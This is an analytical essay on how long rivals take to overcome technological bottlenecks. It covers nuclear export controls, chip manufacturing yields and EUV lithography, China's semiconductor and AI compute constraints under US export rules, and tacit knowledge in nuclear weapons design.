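Controls can also expose a programme. A state that cannot buy openly has to smuggle, and intelligence agencies can trace the suppliers, payments and shipments involved. In 2003, for example, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme later that year. But a state that makes everything at home leaves far fewer traces for them to find. According to MIT News, Kemp found evidence that North Korea may have got round import restrictions by making its own centrifuge equipment. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect from a distance. Controls therefore work best against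 states that depend on imports, which are also the states least likely to succeed anyway.

### When a bottleneck lasts

Sometimes a rival can do without the scarce material. Before the First World War, Germany imported most of its nitrates from Chile, and it needed them for both explosives and fertiliser. The British blockade cut off the supply when the war began in 1914. Germany was lucky that the German chemical company BASF had opened the first factory to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air just a year earlier, and chemists already knew how to turn ammonia into nitrates. With state support, German industry expanded production enough for the army to keep fighting until 1918, although farmers went short of fertiliser.

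The Manhattan Project had to find a substitute too. Copper was scarce during the war, so the project borrowed thousands of tons of silver from the US Treasury and used that instead, according to the extract from Groves's memoir in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded the national supply* (2025). Wellerstein explains that the project also built heavy water plants, for about 1% of its budget, as a back-up in case graphite proved unsuitable. Graphite worked, and the Hanford reactors used it.

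A material bottleneck lasts only while a rival has no second source, no substitute and no cheaper way to produce the material. New uranium deposits ended the Trust's hold on ore within four years. Nobody has found a substitute for fissile material, so enrichment remained an obstacle for most countries until the centrifuge made it cheaper. How much a rival will pay always matters, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake may accept a source or substitute that looks far too expensive in peacetime.

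A rival also finds it easier to catch up over time if the technology it needs stays the same. Kemp argues that states became able to build centrifuges because the technology needed for a bomb had hardly changed while states had become more capable. A bottleneck could last much longer where the leader's equipment keeps improving, as the machines that make leading-edge chips do.

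## Why has state money not closed the gap in leading-edge chips?

China can pay for a chip factory but cannot buy its most important machine, and a new factory needs long practice before it makes chips cheaply. A leading-edge chip is made with the most advanced process in volume production at the time, so the standard rises every few years. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put China's Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC about five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader.

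### How a factory makes a chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds many chips on it at once, layer by layer. For each layer, its machines do roughly the following:

1. They lay down a thin film of material and cover it with a light-sensitive coating.
2. They shine light onto the coating in the pattern of the circuit, a step called lithography.
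3. They wash away part of the coating and etch the film wherever it is bare.
4. They clean and measure the wafer and send it back for the next layer.

The factory then tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and packages the working ones. The American chipmaker Intel (1998) described a process of 300 to 500 steps, in which wafers returned to some areas of the factory more than twenty times.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so yield largely determines the cost of each working chip. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty when production of a new type begins, and fewer than 10% once the factory has enough experience. It also cites an estimate that yield accounted for about 80% of the cost of one common memory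 chip in 1982.

Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects land on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a chip, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. The table compares a phone chip of 1.2 square centimetres with an AI chip of 8, which is close to the largest a machine can print in one exposure. About 530 of the phone chips or 64 of the AI chips fit on a wafer. The defect rates are illustrative, because manufacturers rarely publish their own.

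| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | Working phone chips | AI chip yield | Working AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 470 | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 415 | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 290 | 2% | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the cost of a working phone chip rises by about 60%, while the cost of a working AI chip rises nearly 25-fold. A process can therefore be good enough for making phone chips but far too expensive for making the AI chips used in data centres.

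Designers can avoid some of this loss by including spare parts or by splitting a large chip into pieces. In a sample calculation in *Redundancy and High Volume Manufacturing Methods* (1997), an Intel paper, spare blocks of memory raised the number of working chips from 13 to 22 on a poor wafer, but only from 28 to 30 on a good one. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a piece a quarter of the AI chip's size would have a yield of 37%, so a factory that tests the pieces before joining them wastes far less silicon, although joining them causes losses of its own.

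### Learning by doing

Irwin and Klenow measured how quickly practice reduces costs, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms that made DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Across seven generations of chip, costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. They counted experience as the firm's own past output plus roughly 0.3 times everyone else's, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival.

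The 20% is approximate because costs could not be observed directly and had to be inferred from prices and market shares. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that firms learn most at the start of a product's life, when a newcomer is furthest behind.

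Making more chips may not be enough to close the gap either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, and that some of what they learn applies only to the plant where they learned it.

Intel had trouble moving processes even between its own factories, where engineers had the designs, the recipes and help from the people who had developed the process. In one generation, the second and third factories to adopt a process changed some of the equipment and methods, then needed several months of emergency work to catch up. In the next, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and it took about a year to reach the same yield as the original.

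Intel responded with a rule called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Even the length of a cooling hose had once had a "catastrophic effect" on production. In STVP's *Copy Exactly Establishing Competitive Manufacturing Capabilities* (2024), the transcript of a talk, the Intel executive who imposed the rule recalls telling a meeting of 21 people that they could vote on it but that he had 22 votes. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, a plant manager says his staff spent weeks matching the air quality at a factory in Arizona to that at one in Oregon.

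The rule worked, and two new factories matched the original's yield from the start. So a company can copy a process, but only with more access to the original than any rival has. SMIC cannot inspect TSMC's pipes, and it would have to find out for itself which of thousands of such details matter.

### The machine that only one company makes

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength of 193 nanometres is too long to draw the smallest features in one exposure. To produce EUV light, a machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000°C. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light.

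ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are used to make leading-edge chips. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), each machine costs about $250 million. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but the first chips made with the technology went on sale only in 2019, after billions of euros of research.

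EUV machines took so long to commercialize because the early light sources worked but were far too weak to expose wafers at a commercial speed. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts ASML's demonstration equipment at about 10 watts in 2007 and its early machines at no more than 11 watts in 2012. ASML did not introduce sources of about 250 watts for commercial production until 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. A prototype that produces EUV light may therefore still be a decade or more from a useful machine.

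### What China can make

The Chinese state finances its chip industry through a national investment fund, called the Big Fund, and through state-owned companies and research institutes. Reuters found that since 2019 the state has also offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Asia Times reports that inefficiency and corruption scandals weakened parts of the effort.

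SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, does not use EUV. It seems to print the finest patterns with at least four DUV exposures instead, according to *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*, a Czech news report from Cnews.cz. Printing them this way takes at least four times as long, and each extra exposure can misalign the pattern or add a defect.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined a Huawei phone chip and found that its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in a chip made with Intel's newest process, 18A. But it estimated that the Huawei chip had only about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process achieves. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) adds that SMIC's N+3 process falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency.

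TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, accepts in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC can make phone chips this way, but expects low yields on the much larger chips that data centres use. It bases this on the limits of DUV and the newness of the process, and gives no measured yield. The prediction fits the arithmetic above, though Huawei could reduce the problem by splitting its chips into smaller ones.

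In May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, announced a technique called LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits instead of shrinking the transistors. She said Huawei would use it to start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce its own 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, so the gap would fall from about five years to three.

The first chip to use the technique, the Kirin 9050 Pro, reached the market in the autumn. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Communist Party-aligned newspaper Global Times, repeats Huawei's claim of a 53.5% increase in transistor density. But if Huawei divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one, stacking would raise the figure without any improvement in the manufacturing process. Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*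 (2026) notes that the lower layer is mostly memory and input-output circuits, so Huawei has not yet stacked many logic circuits on top of one another.

The chip's yield is also unclear. *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026), a Russian report, gives the area of each layer as about 1.2 square centimetres and notes that Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may be a sign of production trouble. The 2031 date is therefore best read as a density target, which is a poor guide to cost or energy use.

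China has also made progress with chipmaking machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (The Standard, July 2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), had begun to mass-produce an advanced type of DUV machine. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

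Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had used parts from older ASML machines and struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. The report relies on anonymous sources, but Asia Times notes that a Global Times commentary attacking it did not deny that the laboratory exists.

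China's EUV prototype came about 24 years after the first one, a longer replication lag than any in the first section's table. However, Reuters describes China's prototype as the culmination of a six-year government initiative, so the concentrated effort was much shorter than the lag.

If the Shenzhen machine makes working chips in 2030, that will be five years after its prototype, whereas ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to chips on sale. This comparison overstates China's speed, because making a working chip in a laboratory is much easier than making a commercial product. But China also starts with the knowledge that EUV works and with engineers who have built it before.

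China's known extreme-ultraviolet light sources are still much weaker than ASML's, which reach nearly 600 watts. A team in Harbin has reportedly reached about 100 watts, using a method that some analysts think will be hard to scale up. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a source that it rates at 15 watts. The research firm TrendForce reported that the technology was still three to five years from the market. Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, before losses that ASML's figures account for. The Harbin and Langdao figures are not much of a guide to the Shenzhen machine, whose power is not public.

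### Leads in chips have fallen before

Japan overtook the United States in memory chips in the 1980s. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that firms in both countries started a new generation of chips in 1978 with yields of about 2%, and that by 1982 Japanese firms had reached 39% and American firms 26%. Those yields come from a model fitted to market data, but Intel has also acknowledged that its competitors had higher yields in the 1980s.

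Irwin and Klenow found no evidence that Japanese firms learned faster from experience than other firms. Japanese firms may have caught up because of the technology they received from others. They licensed much American technology during the 1960s and 1970s. NTT, the government-owned telephone company, then gave them designs and production methods for two generations of memory chips at little cost. So state help can close a gap in chips, and in Japan it seems to have worked partly by spreading knowledge.

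Frequent changes of chip generation also helped challengers. Experience with one generation of memory chips noticeably helped firms make the next in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested, so an established firm had to relearn much of its trade every few years. During one change of generation, seven new firms entered the market and five left. By the end of the 1980s, Samsung, a South Korean newcomer, was among the six largest producers of one type of memory chip.

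Intel later lost its own lead in processors, falling behind TSMC in the late 2010s after long delays to a new manufacturing process. Cnews.cz considers Intel's newest process comparable to TSMC's 3-nanometre one, which is no longer TSMC's latest. It may have helped TSMC that it makes chips other companies design, because it could gain experience from many customers' orders at once, though not every contract manufacturer with this business model has taken the lead.

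China has much of what these challengers had. Its government coordinates companies and research institutes, as Japan's did, and its home market is enormous. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, which is a lot of manufacturing practice. But Japanese firms could license the leaders' technology, and TSMC could buy the same EUV machines as Intel. SMIC can do neither, and a change of generation no longer gives it the same chance to catch up, because each new generation depends more heavily on machines it cannot buy.

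Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and their estimates suggest how much a lack of contact with the leaders could raise a firm's costs. Suppose one firm has made 30% of all the chips of a given type and a newcomer has made 1%. If the newcomer learns from others at the usual rate, its costs will be about 18% higher than the leader's. If it learns nothing from others, its costs will be about three and a half times the leader's. China is somewhere in between, since it hires foreign-trained engineers and takes foreign machines apart. These estimates come from old memory chips, so they are only a rough guide to modern processors.

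### Export controls or difficulty?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and in 2022 it added broad controls on other chipmaking equipment. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

Huawei's phones give the clearest evidence that export controls had an effect. TSMC made Huawei's best phone chips until American rules stopped it in 2020, and phones with new Kirin chips did not return until August 2023. Huawei's efforts to shrink its transistors further reportedly stalled after the controls. Three people familiar with China's chip effort told Reuters that restrictions had slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Global Times denied this, but the insiders are more believable because they had no obvious reason to say American policy had worked.

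But the controls were so effective because EUV machines are so hard to make. ASML took 18 years to develop one, even with no embargo against it. No other company has brought one to market, including Nikon and Canon, the Japanese makers of older lithography machines, which were free to try.

China's slow progress in building chipmaking machines before 2018 is poor evidence that they are hard to build, because Chinese chipmakers could still buy most foreign machines and had little reason to wait for domestic ones.

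Comparing Intel with SMIC gives a rough upper limit on the effect of export controls. Intel can buy EUV machines and still trails TSMC by about a generation, so technical difficulty alone can hold back even a rich and experienced company. SMIC's transistor density is closest to that of TSMC's 6-nanometre process, two generations before its 3-nanometre process. Controls probably account for no more than those two extra generations, since SMIC also started with less experience than Intel. This estimate is based only on density, and SMIC is further behind in efficiency.

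Controls may also shorten the lag in the long run by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese machines. *Qualcomm uzavřel licenční dohodu s Huawei, koupí si i její patenty*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz, attributes this view to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think-tank. ASML's finance chief has made a similar argument against a proposed American law, though ASML would lose sales under tighter controls. The argument is still plausible, and it is compatible with what the insiders told Reuters, because controls can reduce the number of advanced chips that China makes this decade and also lead it to make its own machines sooner.

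A working Chinese EUV machine would remove the equipment bottleneck, but SMIC would then have to learn to make chips with it at high yield. If SMIC starts learning in 2030, TSMC and the other established EUV users will have had about eleven years of practice.

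## Does scarce computing power hold AI rivals back?

Chinese factories cannot yet make the best AI chips cheaply, so Chinese developers have had to buy, rent or smuggle foreign ones. Computing power, or compute, is therefore the closest thing AI has to a material bottleneck. A shortage of it seems to have kept Chinese developers from taking the lead. But the measured lags suggest that the shortage delays them by months, whereas a shortage of fissile material can delay a state by decades.

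### How compute differs from fissile material

A bomb of a given design needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but training an AI model has no comparable minimum for compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still train a weaker model and sell it to help pay for the next. Particular uses may still require a minimum level of capability, since a model that always fails halfway through a cyber attack is of little use to the attacker.

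AI developers can rent the chips they need, whereas a state building nuclear weapons must possess its fissile material. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre, so controls on shipments to China don't stop Chinese developers from using chips abroad. But a government with power over a data centre can make it drop a customer, while Groves could not have taken back uranium that the Soviet Union had already mined.

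An AI developer needs compute to train a model and more compute every time someone uses it, whereas a state that has built a bomb can store it for years. A rival that matches the leader's best model may still lack the compute to serve as many customers or run as many copies. But the developer can reuse its training chips to train the next model.

Finally, physics limits how little fissile material a bomb can use, whereas the compute needed for a fixed level of AI capability falls every year as researchers improve their algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Rivals can therefore match older models with less compute. But while a bomb of 1945 design would still be a terrible weapon today, a language model from 2023 is no longer competitive, so an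 AI rival has to keep up with newer models.

### The lag that a shortage alone would cause

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into a lag. It uses effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that the leader's effective compute is C today and grows by a factor of g every year, so that L years ago it was C/g^L. A rival with the same algorithms and 1/R of the leader's compute has C/R today. The rival is level with the leader of L years ago when C/R = C/g^L, which gives g^L = R and therefore:

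L = ln R / ln g

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, g is 15 when algorithms become three times as efficient and 30 when they become six times as efficient. Both values are illustrative assumptions.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's (R) | Lag in months if g = 15 | Lag in months if g = 30 |
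|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 16.2 |

Increasing the shortage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the lag. Even a harsh embargo would therefore delay a rival by months, as long as effective compute keeps growing this fast. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, a tenfold shortage would cause a 20-month lag.

The formula assumes that R stays constant. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the rival's grows tenfold, a rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute goes from 10 months behind to 12 months behind in a year.

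The formula also assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. If the rival's are six months out of date, the lag grows by about two and a half to three months at the growth rates above. If the rival trains on the leader's outputs, it may get more capability from each unit of compute, which would shorten the lag. The formula also leaves out data and staff skill, either of which could make one developer's model better than another's for the same compute.

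Choosing a value for R is difficult too, because developers divide their compute between experiments, training and customers. A rival with few customers can put a larger share into training. The balance between stages of training has also changed. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would fall from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The later stages, which refine the model, would rise from 5% to 55%. An estimate of R that counts only the initial stage would now miss most of the compute that goes into a model.

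### How large is the gap?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Both Chinese companies are fairly small. The gap is probably narrower for companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more money.

National totals are less certain. Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so China may have had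 about half as much computing power as these three American companies.

The same analysis estimates worldwide sales at about 20 million by then. Five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute tracked in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If that share applies to all 20 million, the five companies had about seven times as much compute as China. Under the formula, a sevenfold gap corresponds to a lag of seven to nine months. But the ratio is rough, since the companies use much of their compute for other things and rent some to customers abroad.

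Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls and a shortage of domestic chips hold China back. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip should manage 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, and Nvidia's upcoming Rubin 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. Huawei would therefore need roughly 18 to 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's. It would need only about five where memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a model is generating text.

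Cheap electricity could help China run large numbers of inefficient chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that this does not make up for missing chips and memory. According to TIME, energy could matter a great deal if China obtained more chips, either through looser export controls or by making its own.

### Export controls and the ways round them

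The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to more chips and required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company operated, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

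Neither rule clearly covered renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By 2026 China rented an estimated 23% of its computing power overseas, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank. The French investment bank Natixis cites that estimate in a report covered by The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026), and adds that South-east Asia hosts about two-thirds of what China rents overseas.

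Some chips probably went on to China itself. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap does not prove smuggling.

American policy has changed direction. In May 2025 BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

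BIS then tightened the rules for Chinese companies abroad. The end of the Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether their foreign subsidiaries could still buy advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they needed a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But data centres could keep using the chips they already had, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports.

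### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule aimed at the renting of remote access to GPUs, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

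Sellers of advanced chips now need a licence to supply a data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review calculates the limit as 758 of Nvidia's H100s or 334 of its newer B200s. Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not say, BIS presumes that the seller knew. BIS adds up the compute of digitally linked data centres, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit.

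The limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to do the amount of computation Epoch estimates for R1, and more than four years to do the amount it estimates for o1. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit could therefore repeat the achievements of early 2025 but would need other chips to compete with current models.

However, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences, so many may not have to change anything until mid-February 2027. WilmerHale considers BIS's legal authority unsettled, since BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law to let it regulate remote access. Politics may also weaken the rule, which could turn out to be a bargaining position. It came out three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping,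 and, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), he often threatens or takes action against Chinese technology before meetings with Beijing.

Enforcement has already become stricter in some places. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities. Malaysia told its data centres not to serve any of them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

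### Delays at Chinese developers

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes actual and possible release delays at two Chinese developers, based on Reuters interviews with people familiar with the companies. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

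Moonshot is unusually exposed because it prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary, repeats a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has since looked for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors.

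These accounts are plausible, but they rely on anonymous insiders and mostly describe what might happen. The November rule took effect too late in the month to have caused much of Zhipu's delay, which one of the sources blamed partly on better American defences against distillation. Meanwhile Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

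The formula gives a rough estimate of the rule's potential effect if BIS enforces it fully. If China lost the 23% of its compute that it rents abroad, its lag would grow by only about a month. If Moonshot lost three-quarters of its compute, its lag would grow by five to six months. The rule could therefore set one developer back considerably without changing the national lag much, particularly if other developers with chips in China took its place.

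### Does compute decide who leads?

Epoch AI argues that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Ways to save compute let a rival catch up only if they help the rival more than the leader, and Epoch doubts that most do. Testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. Leaders read their rivals' papers too, and can copy their ideas. Even a rival that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

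Distillation is the exception, because a follower can learn from a stronger model and so benefit from computing the leader has already done, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

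People who think falling costs matter more usually point to DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Scarcity may even have helped. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan says Chinese laboratories are trying to get more performance out of limited compute because they lack both chips and capital. Epoch partly accepts this argument, since a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

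DeepSeek's saving was larger than ordinary progress would explain. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months, and at six times a year it takes about 15. Yet an updated R1 matched o1-preview after eight and a half months. This is evidence that a follower can make up for scarce compute, but Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess, and savings may have been unusually easy to find after the first reasoning models. DeepSeek also knew such a model was possible because OpenAI had already built one.

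The measured lags suggest a smaller advantage for followers. With a tenfold compute gap, the formula predicts a lag of eight to ten months. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average on the ECI, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. At the growth rates above, a seven-month lag corresponds to a five- to sevenfold effective gap. Chinese developers would then get about 1.4 to 2 times as much from each unit of compute as the leaders, which is useful but far less than tenfold.

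This is only a loose test. The Chinese lag has ranged from four to 14 months, which corresponds to effective gaps of about 2.5-fold to 50-fold, so the formula could have fitted almost any plausible estimate of the compute gap. Errors could also cancel out if, for instance, Chinese developers waste compute on weaker software but save it through distillation.

Epoch also suspects that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the overall compute gap has. But the fact that both gaps stayed steady is weak evidence that one caused the other. In Epoch's own data, the gap in training compute has grown somewhat without a matching increase in the capability gap.

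Google and Meta have far more chips than Moonshot, yet Lambert ranked both behind it in July 2026, so compute alone is not enough to put a company ahead. It may still be necessary, since no Chinese developer has led the ECI since 2023, but other differences between Chinese and American developers could also explain that.

Much of the dispute arises because people are asking two different questions. One is how soon a rival can reach a fixed level of capability, which falling costs determine. The other is whether it can ever take the lead, which the compute gap affects. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute could match every model the leader makes, eight to ten months later. That delay would do little to reassure a government worried about a single dangerous capability, but it could matter a great deal to a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead.

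The November rule should be a better test, because it may sharply reduce some developers' compute and barely affect others. If Moonshot falls behind Chinese rivals that train their models in China, scarce compute will be the most likely reason. A longer lag for Chinese developers in general would be harder to interpret, because American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time.

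## Can nuclear weapons know-how be written down, and could it be lost?

A country with enough fissile material still needs the skill to turn it into a bomb. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents leave out. Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, Polanyi's motive was partly political. He feared state planning of science, and if research depended on knowledge too personal for a government to possess, that was a reason to let scientists run it themselves.

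Riding a bicycle is the usual example of knowledge that is hard to write down. Most people who can ride could not say how they do it, and children learn by trying and falling off, not from a manual.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists can be in the same position when he studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. Physicists had published articles about the laser, but no laboratory got one working from the articles alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The articles clearly left something out, though contact may not explain the whole difference, because better laboratories may also have had better contacts.

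### The uninvention argument

Many people who doubt that nuclear disarmament could last say that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Two researchers at the University of Edinburgh disputed this. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement as well as the physics and engineering found in documents.
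2. Designers acquire this judgement by working on real weapons and tests, alongside people who already have it.
3. If all design and testing stopped for long enough, everyone with the judgement would retire or die without passing it on.
4. Textbooks, drawings and computer programs would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to relearn the rest by trial and error. This would be more like inventing the bomb again than like copying it.

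The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), suggests that "long enough" might be two generations. The two men claimed only that the bomb would be uninvented in a qualified sense, since the idea would survive and a determined state could still rebuild it. They hoped that rebuilding would be slow enough for other countries to notice, especially if the state also had to make new fissile material.

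### What weapons designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said they still needed judgement, although they had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion. One said that even the most modern programs left out "major pieces of physics", and another that a prediction was "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy the weapon released. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, but found the subject "too dynamic".

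Factories also needed the designers' judgement. A weapon has thousands of parts, some get nicked or scratched, and throwing away or fully testing every damaged one would have cost too much. Factories therefore reported the damage to the laboratories. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, ruled on 150 to 200 such cases a month for each type of weapon.

Designers also said that a newcomer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of how many fully experienced designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

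These people had a reason to exaggerate the role of judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only tests could teach this skill was a good argument against a ban. But MacKenzie points out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

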